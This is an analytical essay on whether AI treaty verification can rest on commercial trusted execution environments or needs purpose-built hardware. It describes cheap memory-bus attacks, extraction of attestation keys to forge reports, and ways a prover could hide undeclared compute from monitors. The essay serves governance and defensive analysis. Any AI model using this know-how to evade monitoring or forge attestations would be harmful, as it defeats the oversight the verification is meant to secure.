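# Whether AI treaty verification needs purpose-built secure hardware or can rely on commercial enclaves

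## What treaty verification asks of hardware, and the choices on offer

In AI treaty verification, one state, or a body acting for several, checks whether another state is keeping to agreed limits on how it develops and runs artificial intelligence. Most proposals focus on the specialised chips that train and run large models, because a leading model needs thousands of them, only a few companies make them, and inspectors can count them, which is impossible with algorithms.

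Suppose two rival states agree that certain data centres, one of them with 10,000 AI chips, will run only models that both have approved. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither will let the other's inspectors read its models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or the logs of what its users typed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, borrows two terms from computer security for the parties to such a deal. The *prover* is the state or company that owns and houses the chips under inspection. The *verifier* is the party that demands evidence. In a treaty between rivals, each state is the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

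No such agreement is in force. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, according to Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how that would work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes three steps towards slower progress. The last is coordination with authoritarian governments, and he lists checking compliance among its challenges. Researchers from both countries have started on the technical side. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to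 turn political goals into claims that someone can check, with mechanisms that vary in maturity.

"Only approved models" is one such claim. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* offers others: that a set of chips serves models and does not train them, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. (Amodo is a hardware firm with a pilot system under construction, so it has an interest in the field's success.) Whatever the rule, Baker and colleagues split the verifier's job into four parts:

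- The chips really did the work that the prover declared.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
- No large undeclared work ran on the chips the verifier knows about.
- No large undeclared data centres exist.

A cheater will target the weakest check, so the whole arrangement is about as good as that check. Detecting hidden data centres depends largely on satellites, customs records and informants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists these methods alongside reporting by the chips themselves, but puts the chip-based methods in a separate class because they need the cooperation of hardware manufacturers and might need further research. The dispute over secure hardware is mostly about the other three parts.

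A prover with a large data centre could account honestly for 99 per cent of its chips' time and still train a forbidden model with the rest. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. One per cent of that capacity is 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in roughly a hundred days. That total is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

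### A device in place of an inspector

An inspector who could read a model's weights could also copy them, since a model is only a collection of numbers. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, say the ideal solution would be a third party trusted by both states, who would look at everything and report only whether each side had complied. They doubt that the major powers could find one, so they propose using a device instead. The prover's secrets go into the device, where a program that both sides have read in advance examines them and outputs a short answer. Baker and colleagues point out that a bare "pass" or "fail" leaves the verifier very little room to extract any other information.

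Baker and colleagues describe a small pilot of something like this, in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined, using security features that chip makers already sell. Those partners were not adversaries, so their success is little evidence of what would happen if one of them were a hostile government.

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator. Intel's version, TDX, lets a customer run a complete virtual computer on a cloud company's server, while the company's management software can read the virtual computer's memory only in encrypted form. AMD sells a counterpart, SEV-SNP. NVIDIA builds an enclave into its AI chips, and according to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection across a rack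 of 72 AI chips and 36 conventional processors. The industry calls this technology confidential computing.

Outsiders cannot tell from shielding alone what is running inside, so the chip also produces an *attestation*, a signed report stating what software it started with. For example, a company that runs its model on someone else's servers can withhold the key to the encrypted weights until it receives a report that matches the software it expects.

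Such a report is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it. The *root of trust* is the key and circuitry on which all of a chip's signed reports depend. In a commercial AI chip, it includes a secret that the manufacturer installed and vouches for with a certificate. Anyone who obtained that secret, or could certify a false one, could in principle produce validly signed reports about software that never ran, even without having the chip.

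A *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. If the claim is that a server ran only an approved model, the trusted computing base includes the operating-system kernel inside the enclave, because an attacker who takes over the kernel after start-up can replace the program while the attestation report still describes the original.

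### From a dishonest operator to a hostile state

Chip makers designed enclaves for the cloud, where customers run their software on someone else's machines. The customer worries about an administrator with full control of the server's software, or an operator who cuts corners to save money. A technician might also tamper with the hardware, but locked cages and cameras deter most tampering, and the designers focused mainly on stopping software attacks. The chip maker is neutral between the customer and the operator, and has at least a commercial interest in keeping the customer safe.

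A treaty verifier has almost none of these advantages. The prover owns the building and employs the guards, and may have had the machines to itself for months before monitoring began. It may also have leverage over the chipmaker. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies act as one party with the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. Such a party can buy copies of the verification equipment, practise attacks on them in secret, and use only the reliable ones on the real installation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that running a basic evaluation of a model inside an enclave is nearly solved in theory, but that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states.

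There is one respect in which a cheating state is weaker than an ordinary hacker. A hacker can fail a thousand times and try again, whereas a state that wants to keep the benefits of the treaty while breaking it has to stay hidden every time. Cankaya takes from cryptography the idea of a *covert adversary*, whom a verifier can deter without making cheating impossible. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating, deterrence holds as long as

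*p* × *C* > *G*.

Random checks can raise *p* even when the verifier examines only a small share of workloads. Suppose the verifier examines one workload in a thousand, chosen at random, and an examination never misses a false record. A prover who hides 5,000 workloads then escapes every check with probability 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, which is less than one per cent.

A determined state can lower both terms on the left. It can lower *p* by rehearsing attacks on replicas, which makes the checks more likely to fail, whereas the arithmetic above assumed they never do. It can lower *C* by pleading malfunction when caught, because a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software can produce the same mismatched record as a violation. If the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse under false alarms. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure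 of escalating disclosure that ends by attributing the fault to error or malice. Better chips would make honest errors rarer, but the parties would still need that procedure.

While the verifier fears that the prover will cheat, the prover fears that the verifier will steal its weights, code or training data. A monitoring device is possibly foreign equipment placed close to all three, in one of the most sensitive rooms in the country. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, such equipment could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

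These fears lead to conflicting design requirements. The verifier wants detailed evidence from a device that the prover cannot alter, while the prover wants a device that reveals almost nothing and that it can take apart. Each side would trust a device from its own factories and distrust one from the other's. An ordinary commercial chip can raise the same problem, because its maker may well be based in one of the two countries.

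### What "purpose-built" can mean

People who doubt that commercial enclaves are adequate for treaty verification tend to call for purpose-built hardware. That term conflates four properties: being dedicated to verification, being physically hardened, being jointly designed and open to inspection, and using a newly designed chip. A device can have some of these without the others.

A dedicated device does verification and nothing else. Baker and colleagues explain that when the same chip both runs the AI workload and reports on it, tightening security may slow the chip down or delay its release, which gives the manufacturer commercial reasons to resist. A separate device avoids that conflict. Cankaya's proposed monitors, which sit on the data centre's network links, could in principle be built from off-the-shelf components, so a dedicated device does not have to contain a new kind of chip.

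Hardware is hardened if it can survive, or at least reveal, an attack by someone with tools and time. The protection can come from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues mention server enclosures and cameras that would show evidence of tampering, and either could be used with unmodified AI chips. A commercial enclave protected this way is hardened, even though it is neither dedicated nor new.

Joint design and inspection would let both states vet the plans and check that the delivered devices match them. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that produce open designs for security hardware, and notes that some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebook laptops. Mass-market products can therefore have inspectable plans, but a treaty would also need a way to check that devices are built to those plans, and what happens in the factory remains largely opaque.

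New silicon alone reassures nobody, although it is the property that the word "purpose-built" most readily suggests. Every generation of AI chips is new silicon, and a manufacturer could put a much better enclave into its next product and still refuse to show the design to a foreign government. The case for new silicon therefore has to be that it is the only way to get one of the other properties, such as tamper protection inside the AI chip itself.

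FlexHEG, proposed by Petrie and colleagues, would include nearly the full set of purpose-built features: an auxiliary processor that monitors each AI chip's traffic, a tamper-proof casing, a fully open design, and a supply chain that all parties monitor. Even so, the processor would ideally be a standardised general-purpose one, dedicated to the task only by its firmware and its position beside the AI chip.

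### The positions

Four positions have formed, and some authors have a foot in more than one of them.

Gloria Z would build on commercial enclaves and use the market for private AI services to pay for most of the verification machinery. The biggest unsolved problem, in Z's view, is that the hardware is hard to audit.

Others would start with commercial enclaves and move to more secure hardware later. An article in Lawfare calls confidential computing "probably enough to get us started with verification", and Petrie and colleagues outline a path from such products to stronger devices.

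In the long term, however, Petrie and colleagues require dedicated modules that can withstand tampering by states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, likewise calls for narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified.

Cankaya proposes that each state rely on its own processors and that both inspect the simple optical parts connecting them, which would remove the need for chips that both states trust.

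## How a commercial enclave would report on AI workloads

WhatsApp can summarise a user's unread messages with a language model that runs on the servers of its owner, Meta. WhatsApp promises that Meta cannot read those messages, so the model runs inside commercial enclaves, and the phone checks the enclave before sending anything. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a Meta white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the check in detail. A treaty verifier who relied on commercial enclaves would check them in much the same way.

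### From start-up to a signed report

Meta's servers combine AMD processors, which have the SEV-SNP enclave, with NVIDIA H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). When a server starts a copy of the service, a security processor inside the AMD chip computes a *hash* of the software about to run, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The fingerprint covers the firmware, the operating-system kernel and a few start-up files. Those files contain the expected fingerprint of the next layer of software, which in turn checks the application. This process, called a measured boot, establishes which software the machine loaded, provided that the verifier knows the right fingerprints, but not what happens to that software later.

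The service runs as a *confidential virtual machine*, the encrypted virtual computer that SEV-SNP provides. The server's owner still controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among virtual machines. The owner can use it to switch the service off, but not to read the service's memory or replace its contents with older ones. AMD does not claim to stop every side-channel attack, in which a spy infers secrets from by-products of the computation such as timing. Encryption also does not prevent the approved program itself from leaking data by sending it to another server.

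A language model does most of its arithmetic on the GPU, a separate chip with its own memory and signing key. The virtual machine therefore requests a signed report from the GPU, compares it with NVIDIA's published reference values, and shuts down if they differ. If they match, the CPU and GPU set up an encrypted link. The verifier can then be confident that the model runs on a genuine GPU, in confidential mode, with known firmware. However, Meta points out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Meta considers both hard to tap, but that assumption is weaker when the attacker owns the data center.

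The phone then sends a *nonce*, a random number it generates for this connection only. Inside the virtual machine, a program creates a new pair of encryption keys and asks the security processor for a report. The report contains the fingerprints, the firmware versions and a hash that depends on both the nonce and the new public key, and the security processor signs it with a key unique to that chip. The nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new, while the public key's inclusion in the hash assures the phone that only the machine in the report can open its messages. Both protections require that nobody else can sign for the chip, which depends on secrets that the chip makers control.

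In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a remote service checks the reports from both chips before the owner of a valuable model releases its decryption key. This check helps a treaty verifier much less than it helps a company that rents servers, because the prover usually owns both the model and the servers and already has the key. The prover could run an unencrypted copy on any machine from which nobody has requested a report. The check would be more useful for an inspection on neutral premises, where the prover could withhold its weights until it was satisfied with the software there.

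Finally, the phone checks that the signatures lead back to an AMD certificate that Meta built into the app, that the nonce is the phone's own, and that the firmware is no older than a set minimum. It also checks that the fingerprints appear in a log kept by an outside company, Cloudflare, so that Meta cannot quietly give one user a doctored version. The phone does not check the GPU's report itself. It relies on the start-up software, whose fingerprint it has just checked, to have done so.

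Meta releases the logged programs to researchers but keeps the language model private. A WhatsApp user can therefore learn that the model's fingerprint matches the one Meta logged, but not what the model can do. A treaty verifier would need to connect that fingerprint to a model that somebody had tested and approved.

Programs pose the same difficulty. The cleanest solution is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program with an identical fingerprint. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that without one, an outsider can see that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software but not which. The lowest-level firmware is closed-source, so nobody outside AMD or Intel can rebuild it.

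### Why start from what already ships

Gloria Z's main argument for this route is that companies are already paying to build most of the machinery for their own reasons, whereas governments would struggle to make companies worth trillions of dollars install cumbersome compliance equipment, especially in a hurry. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil all run private-AI services with similar designs, in which the customer's software checks an attestation before it sends any data. An auditor could make nearly the same check without seeing any customer's data. On this view, treaty verification would only add some checks to a product that people already buy.

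The customers' money also pays for security work. Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack its design. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2025) puts the effort at twelve weeks. A treaty body could use the results of many such audits. It would also benefit from the equipment's use in thousands of other buildings, where outsiders look for flaws in it every day. A device made only for treaty inspections would have few users to find its faults.

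Z adds that the companies must solve the hardest technical problems anyway, because otherwise they have no product to sell. These problems are that the largest models do not fit on one protected chip, and that customers want to inspect software the company wants to keep secret.

Customers and verifiers both want to know which software handled a given request, and the argument is persuasive to that extent. But a treaty verifier also cares a great deal about what else the GPUs did, which a user of Meta's WhatsApp has no reason to care about and is unlikely to pay to find out.

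### Trials between parties with secrets

The demonstration by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) was small. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the partners used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets. Each side kept its asset on its own servers and published a mock version, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real asset. Both sides then read and approved the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, ran it and shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent nearly all the remaining time agreeing on what to run.

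Two years later, in August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests that used real secrets. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are proprietary. One set of test questions came from the reserve of MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, and no model had ever processed them. The evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. The model processed the questions inside an enclave on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single H100.

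If each party must approve all the code, neither can keep its methods secret, which would be a problem for a treaty as well as for this pilot. As part of the pilot's design, *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting a party black out parts of its program while the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere. That would reassure an evaluator worried about leaks, but a treaty verifier would also worry that the hidden code could train a forbidden model using only harmless arithmetic functions.

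Rewriting Google's software to fit the list turned out to be too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of the code would go uninspected. The builds were not fully reproducible either, and Google's own service signed and checked the attestation report. Google therefore owned the model, ran the machine and carried out part of the inspection. That is a reasonable compromise for a first attempt between partners, but between rival states it would mean that the prover was helping to verify its own claims.

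*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cambridge prototype that addresses another gap, which is that the model people use may differ from the one that passed a test. An enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the score to fingerprints of the model and the test. When a user later sends a question, a second enclave loads a model only if its fingerprint matches the published one, and the answer comes with a signature that links it to the audit. This is close to what a verifier would want from each declared workload under a rule such as "only approved models".

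The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The team stored the weights at reduced precision to save memory, and the model scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent at higher precision on a GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on a comparable machine without one. An unprotected GPU produced the same number for 12 cents, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive, mostly because it didn't use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues guess that a version with confidential GPUs might cost as little as five times the unprotected price, and later measurements suggest it could cost even less.

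These trials support Scher and Thiergart's view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that basic enclave-based evaluation was achievable. They do not settle the pair's doubts about the hardware, because no participant tried to cheat. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the science of evaluation is young, so even a perfectly protected test might miss the property that matters for a treaty.

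### How many chips, and at what cost

When Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype, they listed the lack of multi-GPU support as one of the limits of confidential GPUs. This limit was serious because large models need several chips even to answer a question, but it no longer holds. For servers with eight H100 or H200 chips, NVIDIA introduced a mode that puts all eight, and the four switches that connect them, inside one confidential virtual machine, but leaves NVLink unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink and supports protected groups of up to eight chips. The Vera Rubin rack raises that maximum to 72.

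Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's arithmetic, but it makes copying data and issuing commands much slower. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that matrix multiplication on a B300, a Blackwell chip, ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The rate of copying to the GPU fell from 55 gigabytes a second to 11, because the GPU cannot read the CPU's encrypted memory, so the CPU has to encrypt each item again and leave it in a shared staging area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that issuing a single command took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Software that sends hundreds of small commands for every word therefore slows down a great deal, but the slowdown is very small if it bundles them into one.

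This explains why published figures differ so widely. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil found in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026) that confidential mode increased the delay for each token by about 1 per cent when the software was adapted to it, but more than doubled the delay when unadapted software served a single user.

| Measured by | Chips | Running a model | Training a model |
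|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% less output | no figure |
| Asad and Grunseid | up to eight B200s | 1–3% less output if well configured, 30–40% less with stock software | steps take 11–13% longer, or 24% in one 8-bit run |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% less output; changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test | no figure |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | about 1% to over 100% more delay per token | 18–32% less output |

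The overhead measurements come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and from people at companies that sell confidential computing. All of them would benefit from reporting low overhead, so the high figures are probably not exaggerated. The overhead for running models looks acceptable for a state that wants an agreement, and it should fall as developers adapt more software.

Less is known about training. All these figures come from single servers with at most eight GPUs, while a leading model trains on thousands. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the direct route between GPUs in different servers, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. They did not measure the resulting delay. None of the four sources gives the overhead for a large training run spread over many servers, the workload that most treaty proposals single out.

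### Valid reports of the wrong software

Even if the chip is sound, its keys are safe and nobody opens the case, a verifier can draw a false conclusion from a correct report.

The Trail of Bits audit found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them severe. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains several. When programs start on Linux, they read settings called environment variables, one of which can name an extra file of code to load. Meta's system read these settings after the chip had computed the fingerprint. An insider could therefore have named a malicious file, and the phone would have received a correct fingerprint from a machine that was copying out every message. The fingerprint also did not cover the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables,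 so a dishonest operator could have listed a fake device with permission to read protected memory.

Other findings concerned gaps in the checks around the fingerprint. The reports originally lacked a nonce, so anyone who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the system at first made no security checks on the GPUs, and it did not tie reports to processors under Meta's control, so a compromised AMD chip anywhere could have produced the reports instead. A treaty prover could exploit the same gap by using one compliant machine to produce reports for many others. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log, and a verifier would want a similar list of every declared chip.

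Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits regards the flaws as implementation mistakes, not faults in the idea of enclaves, and expects other deployments to repeat them. That is encouraging for a company that wants its system to be secure. Under a treaty, however, the prover may have written the software, and could deliberately leave a similar gap as a way in and later call it an oversight. Reviewers would have to assume that some of the mistakes were deliberate.

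Old firmware is a separate problem because researchers have published ways to extract encryption keys from older versions of SEV-SNP. AMD issues patches, and its chips compute their signing key from a permanent secret and the current firmware versions, so a patched chip signs with a different key. AMD's certificate for that key states the version. Meta's software instead read the version from the report itself, where compromised firmware could falsify it. An attacker could have passed off a machine running old, vulnerable firmware as up to date, and WhatsApp would have trusted it. The corrected app reads the version from AMD's certificate and rejects anything below a minimum.

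A treaty would have to settle who sets that minimum and how fast it rises. Gloria Z wants the verifier to treat unpatched machines as insecure as soon as a flaw has a fix. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs cannot restart them all within hours, and a prover might have honest reasons to ask for a month. During that month, its reports would carry valid signatures even though people knew how to break the machines that signed them. If the verifier refused the extension, it would have to do without reports from the machines still unpatched. The parties would do well to agree in advance on whether to allow such extensions.

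### The machine next door

An attestation describes only one virtual machine. The hypervisor that started it can start another on the same hardware that runs a different model without monitoring, and neither machine can detect the other. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in the plan to build treaty verification on enclaves.

Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines at once on a server with eight B300s, and each detected exactly the two GPUs assigned to it. They present this separation as a success, and it is one for cloud customers, who want to keep their work private. But if only one of the machines had belonged to the declared service, its report would have been entirely accurate and contained nothing about the other. Yin and Wang also note that customers cannot verify the software that divides the GPUs into groups or the routing tables in the switches.

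The natural remedy is to require a report from every GPU in the building. This helps against a prover who reserves whole chips for unapproved work. It helps less if the prover alternates approved and unapproved work on the same chips, because a report shows what software a machine started with on a particular occasion. Between two reports, the prover could shut down the approved service, run something else and then restart it.

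Gloria Z's data centre with 10,000 GPUs shows how little it takes. If 1 per cent of its capacity, or 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, goes undeclared, the time needed to reach MIRI's strict threshold is

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

The missing 1 per cent could be 100 GPUs working full-time, or every GPU in the building for 14 minutes and 24 seconds a day. Real training does not achieve the chips' peak rate, and at 40 per cent of peak the prover would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. But the verifier has to plan for the worst case, in which the chips do run at peak. To keep the prover below the threshold for a full year in that case, the verifier could leave only 31 of the 10,000 GPUs unaccounted for, about 0.3 per cent.

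The verifier probably could not detect the shortfall from the data centre's output alone. Asad and Grunseid found that repeated runs of the same test varied by about two percentage points, and confidential mode reduces output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on the software. A prover who diverted 1 per cent of its capacity would look like one with slightly worse software. Averaging over many days would remove the random variation, but the prover could still blame its software for the shortfall.

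The GPU's internal counters, which record how much work it has done, would be a more direct source. Confidential mode locks them, because detailed counts can reveal secrets of the running program. A treaty needs an enclave both to protect the prover's data and to reveal any spare capacity, but locking the counters protects the data and hides the capacity.

Gloria Z suggests several ways round this, none of them yet tested in a working data centre. The verifier could meter electricity and network traffic, which show different patterns when a model is being trained than when it is answering questions, or have randomly chosen declared workloads rerun. It could also send surprise challenges that a GPU can answer in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. To cheat, the prover would have to keep all these signals consistent, which is much harder than falsifying one.

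### Would a dedicated module do better?

A module built only for verification would also run software that reads settings, so it could have the same kind of measurement gap as WhatsApp's system, though it should have fewer of them. Meta's enclave contains a Linux kernel, GPU drivers, a container system and the application, and Meta replaces the base image about every week. A device with one narrow job could run a small program that rarely changes, and two states could realistically read all of it. This advantage comes from the device's simplicity, so it would shrink with every feature the parties added.

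A jointly controlled module would also have a problem with old firmware, perhaps a worse one. AMD can write and publish a patch, but if two governments had to approve each change to the module, a known flaw could stay unpatched while they argued.

A dedicated module could have a real advantage in detecting undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the FlexHEG version, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip can take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload. The module watches the whole chip, so it would not matter which virtual machine had put the data there. A module that only collected attestations from virtual machines could not detect work in neighbouring ones, just as WhatsApp's phone app cannot. Neither kind of module could report on a chip that does not have one.

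Where the work is measured matters more here than who designed the chip. A chip maker could in principle add a counter to an ordinary GPU that records the total work done for all virtual machines and includes it in every signed report. A daily total would reveal far less about a program than the detailed counts that confidential mode now hides. The obstacle is commercial, since cloud customers have little use for such a total, and a government would have to ask for it.

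## What changes when the inspected state owns the machine

A cloud company runs the hypervisor on its servers and keeps intruders away from them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave, explains that customers using confidential computing don't have to trust the company's hypervisor, but they still have to trust the company to keep intruders out. That trust is reasonable when the company has a reputation to lose. A treaty prover also runs the hypervisor and controls access to the servers, but the verifier has no reason to trust it with either.

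Opening the server matters because the processor keeps nearly all the data it is working on outside the chip, in memory modules that plug into the server. Data travels between the chip and these modules over the memory bus, a set of wires that anyone can reach once the case is open. The enclave protects data on those wires only by encrypting it, and server chips use a weaker form of encryption than Intel once used in personal computers.

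### What the chip makers leave out

Intel's early enclaves, called SGX, protected up to 512 megabytes of a PC's memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), they resisted attacks on the memory bus because the same data was encrypted differently each time it was written. Servers needed to protect up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the move to servers, the design lost this varying encryption and its protection against anyone altering the data or restoring an old version.

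In today's server enclaves, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes. Someone monitoring the memory bus cannot read the text but can recognise repeats, which can be enough to work out a secret. The processor also cannot check whether the data it reads back is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, where an old entry still looks valid if someone blocks the new one.

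Intel and AMD acknowledge limits in their protection against physical attacks, which a state that owns the machine could attempt. Intel (2025) describes its server memory encryption as offering "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD responded to one attack by saying that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP" and that it planned no fix. NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory, as Meta noted when it described WhatsApp's system.

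### What university researchers have done

These exclusions seemed harmless when people believed that tapping a memory bus required a professional laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but five attacks published since late 2024 cost far less.

| Attack | Equipment | Processors | What the attacker gained | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
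| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | AMD servers | possible access to protected memory | software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | under €50 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | on Intel, reading and changing protected memory, with attestation keys in reach | both: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | about $1,000 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | protected secrets, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
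| TEE.fail (2025) | under $1,000 | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | on Intel, the key behind all reports; on AMD, keys of a program inside the enclave | both: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | under $200 | Intel TDX and server SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | old data passed off as current; on Intel TDX, forged reports | coordinated disclosure with both |

The makers fixed BadRAM, an attack on AMD's enclave, in software. Within a year, the same team had developed Battering RAM, which uses a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work was done, says the attack leaves no trace and can't easily be stopped by a software fix, because the weakness is in the hardware design. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* credits several of the same researchers with an attack that matches this one, and again includes no promise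 of a fix.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices used in Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. A few weeks later, Intel acknowledged in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the WireTap researchers had extended their method to DDR5, the current type, and to three newer families of Intel processors. The researchers had used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

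An inspector might notice a TEE.fail attack because the equipment is bulky and the memory has to run slower than normal. DDRop, published in September 2026, avoids both problems with a compact board that takes minutes to install and works at the memory's full speed. The board costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, which a prover already has.

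AMD added a feature to its Zen 5 chips that hides a protected virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor. This blocked an earlier kind of software attack, but it didn't stop someone from monitoring the wires between the processor and memory. TEE.fail extracted a program's signing keys from one of these chips that way.

Ownership also makes some software-only attacks easier. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a hostile host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge valid attestation reports. It requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the basic software that starts the server. In a cloud data centre, only a privileged insider would have both, but an inspected state that owns the server has both from the day the server arrives.

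### Why a stolen key is worse than a leak

When an enclave leaks, a commercial customer loses secrets. Under a treaty, the inspected state already owns most of the secrets in its machines and gains nothing by stealing its own model's weights. It might steal the verifier's test questions, which would matter, but the verifier could write new ones. Forged enclave reports do more damage because the verifier's other conclusions depend on them.

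An Intel server has a key that certifies the other keys it uses to sign reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then use a computer with no enclave running to sign any report about any software. Unlike a leak, which exposes only what is in memory at the time, a stolen key keeps working after the thief has removed the equipment used to extract it and closed the case.

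The team presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own GPU, so they did not need to steal NVIDIA's keys as well. The software they tested accepted the report, and two confidential-computing applications then appeared to be running on a protected GPU when neither the processor nor the GPU was protecting anything. The verifier relies on the processor's report to learn which program is using the GPU, so the GPU's report proves little if the processor's report is false.

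A stolen key can also hide where a chip is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses chips that prove their rough location by signing replies to servers around the world. The response times show how far the chip is from each server. Someone with a chip's key could answer from a declared data centre while the chip worked in a secret one.

Once a verifier learns that someone stole a key, it has to doubt every report signed with that key since the theft, and it may not know when the theft happened. An honest prover also can't easily prove that it never extracted a key from a machine in its own building.

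Intel can put stolen keys on a revocation list so that verifiers reject them. TEE.fail set up a public bot that produced fake reports, and Intel updated its lists to limit the damage, but a checking tool supplied with the bot used an old copy of the list and kept accepting the fakes. A careful verifier would download a fresh list every time, but that would not help much against a state. Intel learned of this key from researchers who were advertising it, and a state could keep a stolen key secret.

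### One key or a thousand

How much work the prover has to do depends on whether the verifier knows which machine each report should come from. The earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have 1,250 servers if each held eight GPUs. If the verifier accepts any report with a valid Intel signature, the prover can buy one more server, take as long as it needs to extract the key in a laboratory far from the inspected site, and use that key to sign reports for all 1,250 servers.

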